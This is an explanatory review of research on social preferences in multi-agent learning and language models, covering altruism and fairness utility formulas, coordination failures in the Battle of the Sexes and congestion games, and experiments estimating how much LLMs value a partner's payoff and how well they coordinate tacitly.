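Altruism can increase the total while leaving one agent to do all the work, and inequity aversion can reject an unequal outcome that benefits everybody. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two concerns in one formula:

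u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here, a is the weight on the agent's own reward. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ express a stronger preference for equality. The researchers applied the formula to the total rewards that followed an action, so that agents would consider future equality instead of reacting to past differences.

In the film game with a middle option, a player with a = ρ = 1/2 values M at 2 and either unequal match at about 1.87. Unlike a strongly inequity-averse player, this player still prefers an unequal match to no match, which has a utility of 0. An agent using this formula can therefore favour compromise without causing deadlock when there is no middle option.

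Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents and compared them with three baselines:

| Agents | Cleanup runs in which both cleaned | Reward per step, Cleanup | Reward per step, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Team reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity averse | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

With a team reward, one agent always cleaned while the other ate, so identical interests did not lead the pair to the best division of labour. In this version of Cleanup, attempts to clean failed half the time. In an easier version, both agents with the combined preference cleaned in only 6 of 10 runs. The evidence from Harvest is weaker because the comparison used a single random seed. None of these comparisons tested the method against competing methods in larger groups.

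### Estimating what others receive

All these methods, except the selfish baselines, need to know what other agents earn. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but cars from competing manufacturers, for example, have no reason to report their rewards to one another. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, replaced this information with estimates:

1. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does.
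2. It applies the same model to what another agent observes and does, to estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's place.
3. It uses the estimate in an ordinary social preference, either by adding a social term to its reward or by changing how strongly each action affects the next policy update.

The method still requires a good deal of information, because each agent receives the others' observations and actions during training. The estimates match the others' true rewards only if all agents value the same events equally.

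Mohamed and colleagues tested the method on Cleanup with five agents, Commons Harvest with seven, and a game called Escape Room. They ran each chosen configuration with eight new random seeds. In all three games, the best version outperformed a standard selfish learner, both in total reward and on a measure that also accounts for equality. It matched agents that knew the true rewards in Escape Room and Cleanup, but produced less than they did in Commons Harvest, where the large penalty for being fined distorted the learned estimates.

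In Escape Room, agents who are willing to help each other can still fail to coordinate. With five agents, three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, to open a door through which the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Selfish agents never learn to pull it. If two agents are already pulling, an altruist with λ above 1/20 should join them. But if nobody is pulling, pulling alone helps no one, so nobody pulling remains an equilibrium at any λ.

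The learners reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents bore the burden in every episode. The researchers then made agents keep a record of past earnings and give less weight to the gains of those who had been ahead. This spread the burden but reduced the total to about a quarter of the best possible, because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was to bear it.

A similar division arose in Cleanup. The altruists that knew the true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent received nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

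This fairer result depended on the agents seeing the whole map. The agents also estimated each other's future rewards, so they would not mistake an agent cleaning the river for one that would stay poor. When they saw only nearby squares, these estimates became misleading and cooperation collapsed. Altruists that used estimates in the policy update continued to cooperate.

### Preferences over a network

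Agents may care about only some of the others. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in networks and added the rewards of selected neighbours to each agent's own. They compared three preferences: caring about all direct neighbours, caring only about those who formed a triangle with the agent, and caring about those on the shortest path to the most central agent.

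The experiments used Cleanup and Harvest with groups of 5, 7, 9 and 20 agents. The only baseline was a group of five selfish agents without a network. The aim was to explain behaviour, so the study does not claim to outperform other training methods.

When agents in Cleanup cared about all their neighbours, an agent with the most neighbours became the main cleaner and earned the least. In a star-shaped network, this was always the central agent. In a network where two agents tied for the most neighbours, at least one of them cleaned, but their roles varied from run to run. An unequal distribution of concern can thus determine who does the less rewarding work, just as unequal altruism in the Battle of the Sexes led to the film preferred by the less altruistic player.

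The central agent did well or badly depending on whom the agents cared about. When the others cared about those on the path to it, the central agent ate apples while the others cleaned. When agents cared only about members of their triangles, those outside the triangles never cleaned but benefited from the others' work.

### Selfish partners

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with λ = 1/2 cooperates even with a defector and receives 0, and a selfish learner facing it has no reason to stop defecting.

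The danger is smaller in coordination games, where a selfish partner also gains by matching. An altruist that always goes to its partner's favourite film still receives 1, whereas it would receive 0 if both insisted on their own favourites. The designer has more reason to worry if the partner cannot adapt. An altruist that keeps hunting stag with a partner fixed on hare receives nothing, while a selfish agent would switch to hare and receive 3.

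One defence against exploitation is to train an agent to cooperate only while its partner does. A method called approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to the second when the partner seems to defect. The designer must first specify what counts as cooperation, which is difficult when several outcomes qualify.

### Several cooperative outcomes

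Agents that learn to cooperate during training may still fail with partners from another training run. In a working draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, studied this with a repeated, asymmetric version of the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players choose between Bach and Stravinsky:

| Asymmetric game | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
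|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at Bach gives the highest total, and meeting at Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Alternating between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. Each outcome is best by some impartial standard, meaning one that does not depend on which player is which.

Two designers could thus train agents with reasonable but incompatible social preferences. If both agents are altruists with λ between 1/2 and 2, both rank Bach first and the conflict disappears. But if player 2 is inequity averse instead, with α above 1/3, it would rather not meet player 1 at all than meet at Bach.

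The researchers measured self-play, in which an agent plays the partner it trained with, and cross-play, in which it plays an agent from a separate run. They used tit-for-tat agents that aimed for either the highest total or equal payoffs, and averaged the results of 40 runs:

| Aims of the two agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both highest total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both equality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
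| One of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

Agents with different aims never matched, although each cooperated well with a partner that shared its aim.

Agents trained with the same algorithm could also fail to cooperate. The researchers tested another method, called LOLA, in which each learner takes account of how its own changes will affect the other's learning. No one told these agents which cooperative outcome to seek, and separate runs settled on different ones. The two players' average payoffs fell by about half, from 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play to 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious choice, LOLA agents from separate runs cooperated without difficulty.

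*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in a more complex game, where agents move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins required both agents to act together but benefited one more than the other. A fair-minded agent might compensate the worse-off agent by letting it take other coins alone. Tit-for-tat agents sometimes treated a partner as defecting, and punished it, for following a different impartial standard. Conditional cooperation can protect an agent from exploitation, but it can also turn a disagreement about fairness into a conflict.

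### The price of flexibility

The simplest remedy is for the designers to agree on an aim before training. Otherwise, they can train agents that accept more than one. In the draft by Stastny and colleagues, each agent announces which aims it accepts, and a random draw selects one that both accept. If they have none in common, each follows its own default. The designers then face these average payoffs:

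| Aims accepted | Agent 2: total | Agent 2: equality | Agent 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Agent 1: equality | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1: either | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If agent 2 accepts either aim, designer 1 does best by making agent 1 accept only the highest total, which yields 4 instead of 3. If agent 1 accepts either aim, designer 2 does best by making agent 2 accept only equality, which yields 2 instead of 1.5. So it is not an equilibrium for both agents to accept either aim.

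Neither designer gains by accepting only the aim that favours the other, so each chooses between insisting on their own preferred aim and accepting either. This makes the game a version of Chicken. It still has two equilibria in which one side insists and the other gives way, but flexibility lets a designer give up less to avoid failure. In the randomised equilibrium of the original game, played once, the players fail to coordinate five times in nine. When the designers randomise between insisting and flexibility, each insists a third of the time, and their agents fail once in nine.

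This procedure requires the agents to exchange messages, but in their later paper Stastny and colleagues developed a method for repeated games that works without them. Each agent has a list of aims it accepts and starts by following one of them. If its partner appears to be following a different aim on that list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the aims on its list. Agents using this method failed to coordinate only when their lists had no aim in common.

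A flexible agent still ends up following a partner that refuses to change. The researchers call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness. Their method also assumes that agents know each other's rewards and that the designers have listed the acceptable aims in advance, so it will not help if the list leaves out the partner's idea of fairness.

### When altruism adds a worse equilibrium

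Agents that share an aim can still get stuck in a bad outcome, and altruism can help keep them there. The clearest results concern congestion games, in which players choose among resources such as roads, and each resource gets slower as more players use it.

Suppose three drivers each have a short and a long route. Each short route uses a different main road and a different side road. Each long route uses the other two main roads and the side road from another driver's short route, and no two long routes share a side road. Each driver on a main road adds 3 minutes to everyone's journey along it, and each driver on a side road adds 2.

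If everybody takes the short route, each journey lasts 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. If everybody takes the long one, two drivers share each main road and each journey lasts 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 minutes. A driver who then switches to the short route joins two others on a main road and one on a side road, so the journey lasts 9 + 4 = 13 minutes. This saves that driver 1 minute but lengthens the others' journeys by 2 minutes in total.

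A selfish driver switches, and if drivers don't randomise, the only equilibrium has everybody on the short route. Altruists with λ above 1/2 stay on the long route because a driver who switched alone would hurt the others more than the switch would help that driver. They would all prefer to switch together, but each decides alone. Everybody taking the short route is also an equilibrium for these drivers, so altruism adds an equilibrium whose total delay is 2.8 times the lowest possible.

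Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues established in 2010 how bad this can become when delays rise linearly with the number of users. If every player has the same λ between 0 and 1, the total delay in the worst equilibrium can be as high as

(5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ)

times the lowest possible total. This ratio is 2.5 for selfish players, 2.8 at λ = 1/2 and 3 at λ = 1. The bound applies across all such games, so altruism need not make any particular game worse. At λ = 1, the outcome with the lowest total delay is always an equilibrium too. The bound also does not tell us how often learning agents would reach the worst equilibrium, which depends on where they start and how they learn.

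### Weights tuned to one game

Designers must choose how much weight an agent gives to others, and the best choice in one game may fail in another. McKee and colleagues chose a weight of 0.2 on their social term for Harvest and 0.1 for Cleanup. Wei and colleagues chose ρ = 0.6 for Harvest and 0.2 for Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their weights for each game and group size. They found that in Cleanup, a strong aversion to being ahead made agents that knew the true rewards stop eating.

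Testing with new random seeds shows that a result was not a lucky run, but it does not show that the same weights will work in a new game. Mohamed and colleagues ran one limited test of this in Cleanup, keeping the weights and the rules the same but making each apple worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Agents using estimated rewards still produced about as much as agents that knew the true rewards, and divided it more evenly.

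Weights tuned for one game can work badly in another. Hughes and colleagues had their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, but in a single play of the Battle of the Sexes, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts deadlock for any α above 1/2, with each agent insisting on its own favourite film.

Wei and colleagues set a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 for Cleanup. An agent with these weights assigns a value of about 1.4 to meeting at its own favourite film and about 2.2 to meeting at the other's favourite. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to choose either film, each goes to the other's favourite, and they miss each other too.

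## Language models as players: their social preferences and their coordination

Designers wrote the utility functions of the learning agents discussed so far, but they usually don't write one for a large language model. Developers train the model to predict text and then adjust it to give answers that people or other models rate highly, without choosing an altruism weight. Researchers therefore have to infer how much a model values another player's payoff from its choices, as they do with people.

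### Estimating a model's preferences

The simplest way to measure a model's social preferences is to have it divide money. *General Social Agents* (2025) gives AI agents choices that Charness and Rabin first gave to people, such as whether to split money 400–600 or 700–300 with a passive recipient.

Suppose a model can keep 12 and leave the other player with nothing, or keep 10 and give the other 6. If it always picked the option with the higher utility, sharing would show only that its λ is above 1/3. But language models choose partly at random, so we can learn more by repeating the question. Researchers often assume that the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(kΔ), where Δ is the first option's utility minus the second's and k measures how closely the model follows its preferences.

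Suppose the model shares 73 per cent of the time in this choice, but only 27 per cent when sharing leaves it with 8 instead of 10. Then k(6λ − 2) = 1 and k(6λ − 4) = −1, so k = 1 and λ = 1/2.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that language models generate text by a rule of exactly this form. A model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can read the scores directly if the model's internals are open, and can otherwise estimate them from the model's repeated choices.

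Buchanan and Foster studied attitudes to risk in twelve models, but their results also bear on social preferences. The models ranked investments consistently and rejected those that were plainly worse, but changing an option's position in the list could change the value a model assigned to it. In the sharing example, if the generous option always came first and gained 0.6 units of utility from its position, we would estimate λ at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

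Even a good estimate of λ may misdescribe the motive. The model stays ahead of the other player in both sharing choices, so a player who dislikes being ahead, with β = 1/3, could share exactly as often as the altruist. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) encountered this problem in data from people and concluded that giving alone is an unreliable measure of altruism. Offering the model a choice between 6 each and 5 for itself with 9 for the other player would separate the two motives. The altruist would choose the unequal split, while a player who only disliked inequality would choose the equal one.

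Fehr and Schmidt's formula may also fit language models badly. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models could pay to punish unfair divisions of 30 units. They punished more often than people did, and the cost affected their decisions less. Their punishment rose sharply between 15–15 and 16–14, then stayed about as high up to 20–10. The formula's penalty for inequality would be five times as large at 20–10 as at 16–14, so the α we estimated for these models would depend on which divisions we showed them.

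### Minding being ahead more than being behind

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-7B play both roles in ultimatum games over 2 to 10 units. They estimated its α (aversion to being behind) at 0.45 and its β (aversion to being ahead) at 0.54. Typical human values are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. Gemma thus seemed more averse to being ahead than to being behind, which reverses the usual human pattern and contradicts Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β.

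Such preferences would be useful in the film games. The estimates give Gemma a value of 2 for a match on the middle film, 1.92 for a match on its own favourite and 0.09 for a match on the other player's favourite. Gemma would prefer the compromise, but would still go to the other player's favourite rather than have the two end up at different films. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption rules out this combination.

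The estimates are shaky, however. Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, but a player with an α of 0.45 should reject anything below 24 per cent of the total. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies an α of at most 1/8. Gemma's generous offers are also weak evidence about β, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection would also offer a lot. If α is lower than estimated, that would strengthen the conclusion that Gemma is more averse to being ahead than to being behind, but the conclusion could be wrong if β is overestimated.

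None of the later studies discussed below confirms the pattern for another model. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted utility functions to three newer models, but used the same penalty for inequality whichever player was ahead. They cite a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues that estimated inequity aversion from dictator-style choices. Such choices measure β better than ultimatum offers do, because the recipient can't reject the split.

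### Do simple choices predict strategic play?

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They described each model's preferences with the formula

u = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff] − e × |own payoff − other's payoff| + g × environmental benefit

where m, the size of e and g add up to 1. The altruism weight is λ = a/(1 − a), so a = 1/2 means that the model values both payoffs equally. They also estimated how consistently the models chose and, in the games, how far ahead they planned, so that a mistake would not automatically count as a preference.

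The researchers fitted the formula twice, first using 15 tasks in which a model divided money or traded it against environmental benefits, and then using three games of one to five rounds each. The games involved contributing to a public good, contributing to avert a collective loss, or extracting from a shared resource. The model's partner was a simple program whose rule was given in the prompt.

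When the models had no instructions about what to value, all three valued the other's payoff about as much as their own in the choice tasks (estimated λ was about 1), but gave it little weight in every game (estimated λ was close to 0). This difference would matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0. The models' concern about inequality was close to zero in both settings.

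Even in the last round, when there was no future to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their choice tasks predicted, so planning ahead doesn't explain the disagreement. Mistaken expectations about the partner are also an unlikely explanation, because the prompt gave the partner's rule. But a model may care less about a partner that it knows is following a script. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others, so the models behaved somewhat consistently across games.

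Instructions changed the estimates greatly. The average value of a in the games was 0.05 when models were instructed to care only about their own payoff, and 0.93 when they were instructed to care only about the other player's. An estimate of λ therefore describes a model under a particular prompt.

Cooperation in repeated games is a less direct measure of social preferences. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and never in the tenth, which suggests concern for its reputation more than for its partner. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

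Even Opus 4.6 does not look like a simple altruist. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected. With the payoffs in Affonso's main Prisoner's Dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), an altruist considering one round at a time would be more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. No fixed weight λ on the partner's payoff reverses this, so Opus 4.6 was probably reciprocating or thinking about later rounds.

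Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite, cooperating 14 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22 per cent after defection. Affonso knows of no strategy that fits this pattern. With these payoffs, a moderate altruist would also cooperate more often after defection, but it would cooperate with defectors far more often than Llama did. Both models' figures pool ten different games, so neither comparison is exact.

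### Measuring tacit coordination

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) examined more than 20 models. They used the coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option.

Suppose ten players choose a time to meet from five options. Six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first and a second player. In 6 × 5 = 30 of them both players chose Saturday, and in 3 × 2 = 6 both chose Friday, so the index is 36/90 = 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2. Random choice would give about 1, while complete agreement would give 5.

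The questions came from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010, with about 50 people in Amsterdam and 50 in Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions in three versions. Participants either picked an option for themselves, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as a partner. Aharon and colleagues asked each model every question 90 times, using three random orders of the options. The table gives average normalised indices for three versions of Llama pooled together and two versions of Qwen pooled together:

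| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models usually agreed more than people did. But when the researchers pooled seven models from different families, people clearly did better on the Nottingham guessing and coordination tasks.

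People also adapted to the task much more than the models did. Their index rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they had to coordinate instead of just picking. Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities. Much of the models' success therefore came from choices that were already similar when they were just picking.

### Reasoning and culture

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and found that more effort did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, which doesn't help two players coordinate if they see the options in different orders.

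Some failures involved choices that are obvious to people for cultural reasons. Most people who had to coordinate on a time of the week chose Saturday night, while the models were split between two answers. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

A "culture" prompt told models that they were from Nottingham or Amsterdam, that their partner was a person from the same city, and that they should consider what both would like. In the coordination task, the prompt raised Llama's index to 2.59 in Amsterdam and 2.66 in Nottingham, and Qwen's to 2.80 in Amsterdam and 2.31 in Nottingham. For the question about the time of the week, the models' index reached 4.74 out of 5.

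Culture may not explain all of the improvement, because the culture prompt also changed whom the models were trying to match. In the ordinary prompt, the partner was another language model. Prompts that explained focal points or recommended choosing the odd one out had little effect on the mixed group of models.

Models that agree with each other may not agree with people. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario as options. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida. When a prompt encouraged models to choose the most distinctive option, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their index was 2.86, nearly the same as the human index of 2.88, but a model and a person paired together would usually have chosen different options.

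### A cooperative player at the bargaining table

Aharon and colleagues also had the two GPT-oss models play the bargaining table against the recorded choices of Mizrahi and colleagues' 93 students. These are the average payoffs:

| Model and instruction | Model's payoff | Student's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B, no instruction | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B, maximise the total | 29.1 | 32.9 |
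| GPT-oss-120B, maximise own payoff | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B, no instruction | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B, maximise the total | 29.9 | 18.1 |
| GPT-oss-20B, maximise own payoff | 25.3 | 15.0 |

GPT-oss-120B resembled Mizrahi and colleagues' cooperative agent, which assigns every disc to the nearer player. The model rarely disagreed with the students about who should get a disc, so both sides incurred few penalties. Telling either model to maximise its own payoff lowered that payoff.

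The resemblance doesn't show that the model was generous. It might have assigned discs to the nearer player because it expected the students to do the same. But a selfish player should claim any disc that the student has more than a 1/7 chance of conceding, so the model either cared about the student's payoff or underestimated how many discs the students would concede.

### Battle of the Sexes

Several experiments put models in conflict over where to meet. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play a version that paid a player 10 for meeting at their own favourite place and 7 for meeting at the other player's. The models played once or for ten rounds, in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. In half the conditions, each player sent one message before every choice.

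Messages did not reliably help the agents coordinate. Pairs of GPT-4o agents without messages began the ten-round game almost completely mismatched and gradually reached moderate coordination, while pairs with messages improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. In Vietnamese, Llama agents did at least as well with messages as without them, but in English and Arabic they often did slightly better without them. The differences between languages are uncertain because each setting had only ten runs and the results varied widely.

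The initial mismatch is striking because, with these payoffs, selfish players who randomised in equilibrium would choose the same option 48 per cent of the time. Because the game was repeated, GPT-4o could learn from its failures. Affonso's prompts follow the format of another 2025 paper, by Akata and colleagues, on language models in repeated games. They give the rules, then the history of play, then ask for a choice. Affonso also tested two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, but the main results combine them with other coordination games.

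Newer models can do well in a single round. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models without letting them exchange messages. They told each one that its partner was the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. A score of 0 meant doing as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 meant the highest possible total payoff, and −1 the lowest.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium in nearly all the games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower, between 0.47 and 0.60, in the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1, those scores would correspond to the players meeting 67 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent in the randomised equilibrium.

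Some smaller models did much worse. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which would mean that its two copies met less than 5 per cent of the time in the same game. We can't tell from the score whether both copies insisted on their own favourite or both gave way.

Sinishaw and colleagues argue that identical reasoning helps two copies of a model when they need to act alike and hurts when they need to take different roles. In the Battle of the Sexes, two copies that reason alike will both insist on their own favourite or both give way, unless they both arrive at a shared rule such as "choose player 1's favourite".

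Knowing that a partner was identical helped less in larger groups. The researchers had teams of two or three agents play each other, using only the smaller models because of the cost. When each agent had three options instead of two, most scores fell below the equilibrium score.

### Does a model's social preference predict its coordination?

None of these studies estimates a model's social preferences and then tests whether these preferences predict how well it coordinates. The connection may be weak, since in Affonso's results cooperation varied 48-fold between models, while coordination rates ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. But the coordination score includes matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so it could hide differences in the Battle of the Sexes. In addition, the strongest models played only against fixed strategies.

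Prompts that change a model's aims provide more direct evidence. Buscemi and colleagues told some agents to be selfish and others to be cooperative, and pairs of selfish agents earned less in the Battle of the Sexes. In bargaining, instructions to maximise the total led to higher payoffs for both sides than instructions to be greedy. These results suggest that a model's aims can affect coordination, but following an instruction may differ from acting on a preference the model shows without one.

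Theory gives little reason to expect a strong relationship between social preferences and coordination in the Battle of the Sexes. Equal altruism on both sides helps only modestly, and a difference in altruism helps only if both players know about it. A useful experiment would therefore measure each model's preferences in allocation choices, vary what its partner is told about them, and record each model's prediction of the other's choice.

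### Shared training and memorised games

Models may coordinate simply because they learned from similar text. This would explain why Llama and Qwen agreed so often even when they were only picking for themselves. Aharon and colleagues found that models coordinated better within a family than across families. Sinishaw and colleagues found that larger open models did not consistently beat smaller ones, and suggested that training data or later tuning matters more than size.

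Coordination from shared habits is useful when copies of one model have to work together, but it is less dependable with an unfamiliar model or a person. It is also weak evidence of whether the model cares about its partner.

A model may also repeat what its training data says about a famous game. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that earlier models seemed cooperative partly because the games were already in their training data. Affonso used neutral letters for the options and changed them between trials, which hides the usual names but not the familiar pattern of payoffs.

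The questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham had been public for years, so the models' training data could have included the human answers too. But if the models had simply memorised those answers, they should have chosen Saturday night and Florida without special prompting.
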